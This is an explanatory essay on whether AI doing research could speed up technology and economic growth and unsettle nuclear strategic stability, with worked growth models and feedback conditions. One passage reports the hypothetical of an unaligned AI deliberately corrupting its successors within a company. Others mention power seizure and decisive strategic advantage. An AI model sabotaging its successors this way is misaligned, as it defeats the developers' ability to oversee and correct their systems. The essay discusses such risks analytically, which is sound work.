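# How faster, AI-driven technology development could affect economic growth and strategic stability

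## What is the claim, and what terms does it rest on?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to do some of the work in scientific and technical research. Economists, AI researchers and students of international relations disagree about what would happen if these systems came to do most of it. Technology might advance many times faster, economies might grow faster too, and nuclear deterrence between states might become harder to maintain. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician I. J. Good, set out the starting point of the argument.

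In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do research would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. To convey the pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The first atomic test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Because people themselves would not speed up, they also imagine the century's technological change taking the usual time, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

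### Five claims that can fail separately

The argument contains five claims:

1. AI systems can do research, including research on AI itself.
2. Much more research effort makes technology advance much faster.
3. Faster technology raises the growth rate of the economy.
4. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) need far better alignment than today's if they are to do this work. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking.
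5. A state that gets there first, or whose rivals fear that it will, may upset the balance between armed states.

Research leads to new technology, and technology leads to growth, so doubts about each step compound. If AI-driven research has a 70% chance of arriving, and each of the next two steps has a 70% chance given the one before it, the chance of faster growth by this route is about 34%.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates "narrow" from "broad" AI capabilities because systems might improve quickly at the tasks that AI research needs while the work that the wider economy pays for hardly changes. Economic growth could also lag even if technology advances quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must still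 pass through procurement and production.

Growth might also speed up without machines smarter than people. The economist Robin Hanson argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* in 2008 that machines matching people at most important mental tasks would be enough. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes one way this could happen, in which spending on chips and robots leads to more such spending over five to twenty years.

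Alignment is needed even before the economy changes. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if AI systems build their own successors inside a single company, one unaligned system could deliberately corrupt all the later ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse list other problems that would remain even if alignment succeeded, including new weapons and a seizure of power by whoever controls the AI.

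The claim about armed states depends least on the other four, because belief alone can make it true. Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified worries about a rival's first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis. Refuting the economics would therefore not remove the danger of war unless it also convinced the governments concerned.

### Growth, technology and research effort

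Output is the value of all goods and services an economy produces in a year. It can rise simply because there are more people. Output per person, which is total output divided by population, rises only when the average person produces more, and it is the better guide to living standards.

Doubling times make the differences between growth rates easier to see. At an annual growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. For small rates, this is about 70 divided by the percentage growth rate.

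| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Output after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 101 |
| 1% | 70 years | 110 |
| 2% | 35 years | 122 |
| 3% | 23 years | 134 |
| 18.9% | 4 years | 566 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 1,379 |
| 100% | 1 year | 102,400 |

80,000 Hours estimates that growth was perhaps 0.1% a year after farming began and over 1% during the Industrial Revolution. Its essay also reproduces a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas chart that shows output per person following a trend of 1.9% annual growth since 1870. Writers on AI commonly use "explosive growth" to mean growth in world output of 30% a year or more, about ten times today's rate. At 30% a year, output grows almost fourteenfold in a decade, an increase that would take about 132 years at 2%.

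Economists use "technology" to mean all the knowledge that lets the same people and materials produce more, including designs, recipes, production methods and ways of organising a firm. In an IEEE Spectrum essay, Hanson argues that most of the small gains in technology come from people who build and use things rather than from research laboratories. If he is right, large numbers of automated researchers would speed up only part of technological progress, at least until machines also build and use things.

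Research effort is the combined input to research: people, AI systems, equipment and computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure the AI part by asking how many remote human researchers would make an equivalent contribution. They estimate that human research effort grows about 4% a year. They put the growth of AI research effort at 25-fold a year, by multiplying a tenfold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models by a 2.5-fold yearly gain in the computing power available to run them. At these rates, human research effort doubles in roughly 18 years and AI research effort in roughly 11 weeks. The comparison assumes that current trends last until AI matches the human research workforce, and it counts only thinking, leaving out laboratories and instruments, which do not multiply 25-fold in a year.

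How much that imbalance matters depends on an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another while everything else stays fixed. If the elasticity of technological progress with respect to research effort is 0.5, a 1% rise in effort raises the pace of progress by 0.5%, and a hundredfold rise raises it tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.25, the same hundredfold rise in effort raises the pace only about threefold. People who agree on how many automated researchers there will be can therefore still disagree widely about what those researchers would achieve. For a feedback loop with several steps, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the steps' elasticities, so one unresponsive step weakens the whole loop.

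### Where the idea came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every cognitive field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice. An AI could be superintelligent without having deeper insight than people. For example, 80,000 Hours describes a worker of human ability that thinks sixty times faster, copies itself instantly and shares whatever one copy learns with all the others.

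Good called his version an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He opened the paper by stating that human survival depended on building the machine early, but he made its benefits conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Cunningham and colleagues think "unquestionably" is too strong, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and the process may then slow down.

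Good's phrase now has two meanings, and confusing them leads to faulty arguments. The looser meaning is a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI doing AI research. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes years of progress compressed into months or less when it introduces *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

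The stricter meaning, which Cunningham and colleagues adopt, is that capability becomes infinite in finite time. For example, if capability first doubled in a year and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, a formula would fit infinitely many doublings into two years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to do this, since some limit would intervene first. He also shows that growth can outpace every exponential curve without becoming infinite in finite time. So a proof that the infinite case is impossible would not rule out ten years' progress in one year.

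Hanson approached the subject through economic history. In his IEEE Spectrum essay, he estimated that the number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15. Growth therefore sped up roughly 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. If a third transition followed the pattern, he wrote, world output would double in a week to a month. His own figures imply three weeks to three months (15 years divided by 250 and by 60), and two transitions are a weak basis for a forecast. The economic reasoning is stronger than the extrapolation. Wages make up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace human labour would ease the shortage of the economy's scarcest input, and factories can make machines much faster than people can raise and educate children.

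The philosopher Nick Bostrom moved the discussion towards power. Rendall and colleagues cite his book *Superintelligence* (2014) among works arguing that whoever reaches superintelligence first might take over the world. A "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Whether AI could give a state such an advantage is a separate question from whether AI would make anyone rich.

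Much then depends on how suddenly the change comes. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2018 post on this question in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano revisited some of Hanson's arguments. Christiano expected world output to complete a doubling within four years before it first doubled within one. He called that a slow takeoff, though a four-year doubling means growth of almost 19% a year. He reasoned that a cruder version of AGI should be easier to build and nearly as useful, so weaker systems would already have transformed the economy by the time AGI arrived. Cruder versions of a technology usually do come first, and he saw nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

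### Strategic stability

The terms used in the claim about armed states also come from work on nuclear weapons. Strategic stability is a condition in which no armed state gains by striking first or by racing to arm, even in a crisis. The central mechanism is that the fear of being attacked first can itself be a reason to attack, which the economist Thomas Schelling worked out at length in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

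In a simplified case, two rivals each keep 100 missiles in fixed silos, with three warheads on each missile. The side that fires first can launch 50 missiles, carrying 150 warheads, at the other's 100 silos. If the warheads hit, the attacker has 50 missiles left and the other side has none. Both governments know this, and each knows that the other does, so in a severe crisis a government that does not want war may decide that waiting is riskier than attacking. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would have to use all 100 missiles to target all 100 silos. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, cites the American plan to remove the extra warheads from land-based missiles as an example of policy made for the sake of stability.

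Hiding the weapons does more to protect them, because a state with missile submarines at sea, or launchers that keep moving, can expect some of its force to survive any attack. It then has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. When both sides have this capability, neither can disarm the other, and striking first brings ruin. Strategists call this mutual vulnerability. Under it, a missile defence can count as a threat, because it might stop the missiles that survive a first strike. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's thought, says this reasoning arguably provided the intellectual basis for the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

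Theorists usually divide strategic stability into crisis stability and arms-race stability. A crisis is stable if neither side has, or believes it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. Arms-race stability is the absence of a similar reason to build up or improve one's forces. Acton treats first use and buildup as responses to the same fear on different timescales. In August 1978, for example, two Soviet submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, and the United States raised the alert at five bomber bases and dispersed their aircraft. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that Washington had examined a plan for a first strike, which seems to have been part of his motive for sending missiles to Cuba. No state has ever used a nuclear weapon because it feared an imminent nuclear attack, so the case for taking that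 danger seriously rests on war plans and on alerts like the one in 1978.

Some officials and scholars use "strategic stability" much more broadly, to mean the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear powers or even a generally peaceful world. Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter criticized the narrow meaning in 1988, objecting that it treats a mistaken fear of attack as the main motive for war. Acton grants that politics drives most conflicts, but replies that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, it still matters whether anyone feels pressed to fire first. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that states trying to coerce rivals or protect distant allies do not always want stability. In July 1961, for example, with West Berlin under threat, Schelling himself advised President Kennedy to plan for limited nuclear strikes to raise the risk to Moscow.

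Non-nuclear weapons can also upset the balance. Acton included precise conventional missiles and missile defences because either could threaten a second strike. AI would also threaten one if it could find hidden submarines or direct a defence that stops every missile. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues survey worry about this prospect. The political scientist James Fearon doubts it because he expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues add that AI capability is harder to count than missiles and aircraft, so two governments can reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead in the same rivalry.

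## Why did growth stop speeding up, and how could AI restart it?

For most of history, world economic growth kept speeding up. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reports that annual growth in world output first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. In the countries with the most advanced technology, however, output per person has grown at a trend rate of about 2% a year for 150 years, and computers and the internet did not raise that rate.

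Population growth explains part of the contrast, but Davidson finds that growth in output per person in the United States, England and France also sped up over the longer run. Extending the trend of the last 150 years implies that output per person will keep growing by about 2% a year, while extending the trend of the last 10,000 years implies that world output will be growing by 30% a year within decades. Choosing between these forecasts requires knowing why the acceleration stopped.

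### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) explains the long acceleration in growth by a feedback loop between population and ideas. An idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. So the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people.

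Kremer adds Thomas Malthus's assumption that technology limits population. Land is fixed, so extra people lower output per person, and population grows until income per person falls to the level where births match deaths. Better technology therefore increases population rather than income per person. This fits the historical record. Living standards barely rose for thousands of years even as technology improved and population grew, a pattern Jones (1999) set out to explain in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*

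Together, the two assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size. Kremer tested this on 37 periods from one million BCE to 1990 and found that annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. For 1900, when the population was 1.6 billion, his fitted line gives a growth rate of 0.85% a year, compared with the recorded 0.83%. He also found that among societies that had no contact with one another, those with more land, and therefore larger initial populations, advanced faster.

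In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot extended a similar curve and concluded, presumably in jest, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. Kremer's fuller model allows for this slowdown. Because population cannot grow arbitrarily fast, technology eventually grows faster than population and incomes rise. Above a certain income people have fewer children, partly because parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time raising children, and partly because education lasts longer.

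Economists call this change the demographic transition, and Davidson dates it to about 1880. Before it, more output led to more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Afterwards, richer societies kept buying more machines but no longer had more children. This broke the feedback loop, and the growth rate in frontier economies levelled off soon after.

### The dispute over ancient data

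Kremer's population figures for the period before 200 BCE are estimates based on archaeological and anthropological evidence, and he defends them in several ways. Random errors should hide the pattern of larger populations growing faster, because an undercount makes a population look smaller and its later growth look faster. The pattern also survives when he drops everything before 200 BCE, and it appears in three other sets of estimates. None of these defenses rules out an error that all the estimates share. The economic historian Brad DeLong cautions in a paper on the Equitable Growth site that estimates can agree with one another without being correct.

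Figures for ancient output are even less reliable. According to Hanson (2000), DeLong found a simple relation between population growth and output per person in data from roughly 1850 to 1950, then used it to infer earlier output from population. Fitting a curve to a series built this way therefore partly means fitting it to the population data again.

David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted one smooth curve to world output back to 10,000 BCE. Extended forward, the curve approaches infinity by 2047. But growth had already stopped accelerating as fast as the earlier pattern implied. Growth took about 6,400 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, then about 500 more to reach 3%. If the next tenfold rise had been quicker by the same factor, growth would have reached 30% around 1940.

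Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, cite Ben Garfinkel and Roodman and call the debate over the data and the model's fit reasonable, but they still think the population model captures the main dynamics. That seems fair, since even large errors would not turn the tiny growth rates of prehistory into modern ones. The data show that growth rates have risen a great deal, but they are too poor to show whether the rise was smooth or came in a few jumps, and much too poor to estimate when explosive growth would occur.

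### Why steady growth needs ever more researchers

Kremer's simple model has a problem after 1900. It makes technological growth proportional to the number of people inventing, and the number of researchers has risen enormously while growth has not. Charles Jones proposed a repair in 1995, on which Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, base much of their analysis. Apart from a constant that sets the units, his equation is

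dA/dt = R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how much it rises per year, and R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well research can be divided among people working at the same time. Doubling the effort doubles progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, for instance because teams duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, the same effort always yields the same percentage improvement, but if β is positive, that percentage shrinks as technology advances.

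The long-run result takes two steps. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

g_A = R^λ A^(−β)

This rate can stay constant only if the rise in R^λ exactly offsets the rise in A^β. The first grows at λ times g_R, the growth rate of research effort, and the second grows at β times g_A. Setting them equal gives

g_A = λ g_R / β

So technology grows steadily only while research effort keeps growing, a pattern called semi-endogenous growth. Permanently doubling research effort speeds up progress at first, but the growth rate gradually falls back to what it was before. If λ/β is one third, the level of technology ends up about 26% higher than it would otherwise have been.

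That value of λ/β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). Warsh quotes their finding that US research productivity halves every 13 years in *The great productivity stagnation*. To keep growth constant, research effort must therefore double every 13 years, which means growing at ln 2 / 13, or about 5.3% a year.

In a 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured American research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Between the 1930s and the 2000s this effort rose 23-fold, while research productivity fell 41-fold. Because effort rose by less than productivity fell, the growth rate of technology fell by a little under half. Research productivity has also fallen in narrower areas. Doubling the density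 of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and research productivity in crop yields falls by about 5% a year.

The 5.3% requirement depends on how fast technology is meant to advance. With λ/β at one third, effort must grow three times as fast as technology, so 1% technological growth needs 3% more effort each year and 2% needs 6%. People cannot supply such increases forever, because the share of the population doing research cannot exceed 100% and population growth is slowing. Davidson therefore regards stagnation this century as highly plausible unless AI changes this.

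### What changes when output can buy workers

An economy can use its output to build more machines but not more people. AI that could do people's work, with robots for physical work, would remove that limit.

1. Today, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only about 26%, because machines and other capital earn about a third of income and most of the extra machines lack workers.
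2. If AI systems can do the workers' jobs, the economy can double its machines and its workers together. A second set of factories with a second workforce makes as much as the first, so output doubles.
3. Output can also pay for more research, done by AI. A design is not used up when a second factory adopts it, so better technology raises the productivity of the old factories and the new ones alike. With λ/β at 0.32, twice the research resources eventually raise technology by about 25%.
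4. Doubling everything that output can buy therefore multiplies output by about 2.5. Part of that output goes into the next round of machines, AI workers and research, and each round returns more than the last one took.

Economists call this increasing returns to accumulable inputs, meaning inputs that an economy can increase by investing. Erdil and Besiroglu give a general condition. Let κ (kappa) be the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in all machines and AI workers, with technology held fixed. Growth keeps accelerating if

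κ + λ/β > 1

If AI does research but people still do all the production work, κ is about 0.33 and the sum is 0.65. If AI can do both, κ is about 1 and the sum is 1.32. Some inputs, such as land, will stay fixed, but κ could fall to 0.68 before the condition failed. The argument holds even if ideas get much harder to find. It depends far more on step 2, in which machines replace people across most of the economy, not only in desk jobs.

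### A growth rate that rises with output

A small calculation shows how quickly such a loop can run away. Suppose the growth rate g depends on output Y as

g = g0 (Y/Y0)^ψ

where g0 and Y0 are the growth rate and output at the start, and ψ (psi) is the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to output. Take g0 as 3% and ψ as 0.5, so that a fourfold rise in output doubles the growth rate. These values are chosen for illustration.

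Output rises each year by g times Y. Writing y for Y/Y0, this gives dy/dt = g0 y^(1+ψ), and the solution is

y = (1 − ψ g0 t)^(−1/ψ)

The bracket reaches zero, and output becomes infinite, when t = 1/(ψ g0). Here that is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years.

| Years from start | Output (start = 1) | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% |
| 20 | 2 | 4.3% |
| 40 | 6 | 7.5% |
| 60 | 100 | 30% |
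| 65 | 1,600 | 120% |
| 66 | 10,000 | 300% |

The first doubling takes 19.5 years, and each later doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. For the first few decades, the growth figures would look almost normal to an economist.

No real economy would follow the equation to the end. In an earlier version of their review, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) treat such curves as paths an economy might follow until land, energy or some other input becomes scarce.

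How soon that would happen matters more than whether it would. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that the world lacks enough of the resources in current use to produce even 30 times today's output. In the example, output passes that level after about 55 years, when growth is roughly 16%, so a hard limit there would end the acceleration before growth became explosive. Trammell and Korinek are less worried, because natural resources earn under 5% of income and people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If energy use rose in step with output, the economy in the example would not need all of that sunlight until its final year. The two views differ largely because the first counts only resources in current use, while new technology can change which resources an economy needs.

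In the equation, output also becomes new capacity immediately, but chip plants and power stations take years to build. People may also change their behaviour. The previous loop broke because parents wanted fewer children, long before the planet ran out of room.

### How likely is it?

New technologies usually raise output once without changing its growth rate, so many economists doubt that AI will be different. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence agrees that systems like GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, fit this pattern. But it attributes modern growth to a roughly thousandfold rise in innovative effort over 2,000 years rather than to any single invention, and guesses that very advanced AI could raise that effort by another factor of 100 or more. In the Jones model, with λ/β at one third, a single hundredfold rise in effort would eventually make technology about 4.6 times better, equivalent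 to 77 years of progress at 2% a year, but growth would then slow. Lasting acceleration requires the feedback loop, in which rising output expands the AI workforce.

In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, Davidson concluded that economics does not rule out explosive growth. Models of the distant past and models of the recent past both tend to produce explosive growth once machines can replace labour. He adds that even someone who trusts no model should hesitate to assume that 120 years of steady growth will continue indefinitely, because the growth rate had increased so many times before.

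The experts Davidson cites were far more sceptical. In the most thorough survey he could find, they expected output per person to grow by an average of 2.1% a year to 2100, and all of them thought it 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. But the organisers had shown them growth data only for the twentieth century and had not mentioned advanced AI, so the survey is weak evidence of what they would expect if machines could do most work. Davidson also takes seriously the objections that no part of the economy yet shows explosive growth and that 30% growth is far above any rate on record. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he tentatively puts the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

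Their own estimate is higher, at about an even chance of both widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100. Part of their confidence comes from a model with no technological progress, in which growth exceeds 30% a year because AI workers are cheap to add. Their best guess is that the computing needed to match one human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, growth in the model passes 30% if the economy saves and invests at least 20% of its output, which many countries already do.

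The result depends heavily on the price. At $150,000 per worker, the economy would have to save everything it makes, according to the same formula. The lower figure also assumes software as efficient as the brain, and it covers computing and electricity but not a robot's body. The argument is fairly strong for office work but weaker for building, nursing or farming, where the body may cost more than the computing and electricity.

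Erdil and Besiroglu review nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, problems with alignment and slow automation. They give particular weight to inputs that are hard to increase quickly, such as land and energy. But they note that critics rarely quantify the limit, and one that binds only after output has grown a hundredfold would still allow explosive growth until then. Another objection is that people will keep preferring goods and services made by other people. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that this underrates AI that can truly substitute for a person across a wide range of tasks. They do not claim to have settled the matter, partly because all such forecasts apply economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

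### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production raises growth more reliably than automating research, which is where forecasts of AI-driven growth often start. Once machines can make more machines, the supply of workers no longer limits growth. If a machine produces output worth half its own value each year, and its owners reinvest 60% of that output, the stock of machines grows by 30% a year (ignoring wear), even without new inventions. If the machines also improve, growth speeds up.

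Fixed natural resources slow this process but do not undo it. If land and other resources earn 5% of income and technology improves by 1% a year, Trammell and Korinek's formula gives long-run growth of 20% a year with automated production. With the same improvement in technology, growth is only 1.5% a year when capital earns a third of income and labour does not grow.

Automating only research has a much smaller long-run effect. In their main case, output needs machines and human workers in fairly fixed proportions, so a shortage of workers limits the production of new computers. Runaway growth then occurs only if λ/β exceeds 1. If λ/β is one third, automation raises the long-run growth rate of technology from one third of population growth to one half. With population growing by 1% a year, technology growth would rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

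Research could still speed up sharply in the years in between. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The stock of chips has been doubling roughly every ten months. Even a temporary burst of research might last long enough to yield machines that automate production.

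The value of one third describes human research, which has expanded by recruiting people of lower average ability. An AI laboratory could instead run many copies of its best researcher. Correcting for the decline in ability, Ekerdt and Wu put λ/β at about three fifths. In semiconductors alone the ratio may be near 5, which is one reason to treat feedback within AI research separately. But research may depend on experience that only a working economy generates, in which case even millions of highly able virtual scientists would run short of things to learn from.

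The 2020 version of the review distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date, as in the worked example.

| What AI automates | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| Production, with technology fixed | Fast but steady growth |
| Production, with technology improving steadily | Type I explosion |
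| The same, but natural resources earn 5% of income | Steady growth at 20 times the rate of technological progress |
| Research alone, with λ/β at one third | Technological growth rises from one third to one half of population growth |
| Production and research, even if natural resources earn 5% of income | Type II explosion |

Both kinds would end when some input ran out. The practical difference between them, long before that point, is how much warning people would get from the growth figures.

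### If the Jones model is wrong

Many growth theorists reject the idea that steady growth needs ever more researchers. Philip Trammell describes their main alternative in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*. In these models, a research team of constant size can improve a product by the same percentage every year indefinitely. As the population grows, it develops more kinds of product, so the number of researchers per product stays the same. The total number of researchers can therefore rise for a century without speeding up growth.

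Bloom and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by showing that research productivity falls even within single products. But their evidence also fits the possibility that firms replace products that have become too hard to improve with new ones that have more room for improvement. Trammell thinks that ideas getting harder to find explains most, but not all, of the decline in research productivity.

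He also found that nearly all of the rival models have a strange implication. They assume that a fixed team can keep a product improving steadily, so moving every researcher onto a shrinking range of products would make those products improve faster and faster. They also assume that enough of an old product can make up for the lack of new ones. Under these models, a country could at any point have produced infinite output almost instantly by cutting the range of goods it makes.

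Trammell sees two possible explanations, with opposite implications for AI. One is that extra researchers working on the same product soon stop helping, because no team, however large or brilliant, can double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Bloom and colleagues' data do not rule this out, because they determine only the ratio of λ to β, not whether both are large or both tiny. If this explanation is right, automated researchers would do little to speed up technological progress, and explosive growth would have to come from machines building machines. The other explanation, which he thinks is much less plausible, is that the world has wasted most of its research on needless variety. In that case, AI researchers that coordinated better could cause explosive growth even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the scientists of several generations ago.

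In other models, growth depends on the incentive to invent. A firm pays for research because a successful invention earns profits until a better one replaces it. If AI made inventions arrive much faster, each would earn money for a shorter time, and firms might invest less in research. Trammell and Korinek cite one model in which partly automating research lowers the growth rate. Others blame red tape and changes in scientific culture for the fall in research productivity. If they are right, additional researchers would face the same obstacles.

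These theories most weaken forecasts that rely on automated research alone. They weaken forecasts in which machines can do all the work of production less, because the number of machines can grow whichever theory of ideas is correct. Even if there is a limit on how fast any product can improve, Trammell expects the growth rate to keep rising after full automation, though perhaps slowly.

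## Would AI that does AI research keep speeding itself up?

AI research has a shorter feedback loop than most other research. A new chip design takes years to reach the market in quantity, but a company can use better AI software in its next round of research almost immediately. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, with the stock of chips roughly constant. This would require AI progress to keep getting faster without more people, chips or other outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

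Using AI to do AI research does not guarantee that the research will keep speeding up. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, yet progress in chips has needed more and more researchers. Whether AI research keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

### The feedback condition

Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better algorithms let a company train a more capable system on the same chips. That system then adds to the company's research effort, which improves the algorithms again. They measure algorithms by how little computing it takes to train a model to a given standard. By one such measure, algorithms for training a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, became about 700 times more efficient between 2019 and 2026.

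Let s be the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in capability, and c the percentage rise in capability from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency. In the Jones model, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to R^λ A^(−β), where R is research effort and A is now algorithmic efficiency. If people and chips stay fixed, R rises in proportion to A^(sc), so the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to

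A^(λsc − β)

This rises as algorithms improve only if λsc is greater than β. Dividing by β gives the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration:

(λ/β) × s × c > 1

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. If the three factors multiply to 0.75, a 1% improvement in algorithms from an outside source leads to further improvements of 0.75%, then 0.56% and so on, and the total gain levels off at 4%. If they multiply to more than 1, each round adds more than the last.

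### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the return to research is about 1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the number of researchers and the supply of chips for experiments. When growth is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, or ln 3 / ln 3 in this case.

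They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. Among past models, those trained with ten times as much computing power scored about 15 points higher. They assume that making algorithms ten times more efficient would raise the score by the same amount. If each additional ECI point multiplies capability by the same factor, c is about 6.5.

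Nobody has measured s directly, but with the other factors at 1 and 6.5, each ECI point has to add 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort to meet the condition. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

Actual gains seem to have been below the threshold. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown conclusively that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic staff reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% a point. Meeting the threshold would have taken an almost twelvefold rise. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Faster staff also speed up only part of the research,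 since experiments need chips as well.

The result depends heavily on the return to research. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, estimates that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting gains from every stage of development. Cunningham and colleagues list this estimate but do not use it in their calculation. If research effort still triples each year, the return to research becomes ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7% a point. A fourfold uplift now meets the threshold, but a twofold uplift, about 4% a point, is still too small.

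| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Research uplift over 16 points | Product of the three factors |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2x | 0.28 |
| 3x | 4x | 0.56 |
| 10x | 2x | 0.59 |
| 10x | 4x | 1.18 |

The last row may overstate the return to research, because research effort has probably also grown more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort also grew tenfold a year, the return to research would go back to 1 and the threshold to 15%.

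Averaging over 16 points has the opposite drawback of hiding any recent strengthening of the loop. Suppose the first eight points raised productivity by only 20% and the last eight brought the rest of the fourfold gain. The recent rate would then be about 15% a point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think s is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calculation is a fair reason to doubt that AI progress has been speeding itself up since early 2025, but it is a poor guide to the next few years.

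### If AI did all the research

The condition becomes simpler once AI does all the research. With a fixed stock of chips, software that runs twice as efficiently supports twice as many automated researchers. Research effort then rises in proportion to software efficiency, so s × c equals 1, and progress accelerates if the return to research is above 1.

That return is about one third for the economy as a whole, and seems to be higher for AI software. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. These estimates are very uncertain. In two of the subfields, the 90% range extends below 1, in one case as low as 0.38.

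Chan and colleagues calculate how software would progress under the average of these estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate of software would be proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of software quality would raise the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling would take 76% as long. Starting from one doubling every 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

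The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is unusually high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would raise the pace of progress 2.6-fold, whereas growth economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Setting λ to 1 while keeping the ratio of λ to β the same still produces acceleration, but lengthens the 17 months to about 23. Software would also have to improve almost 4,000-fold over that period, instead of about 360-fold, without any fall in the return to research.

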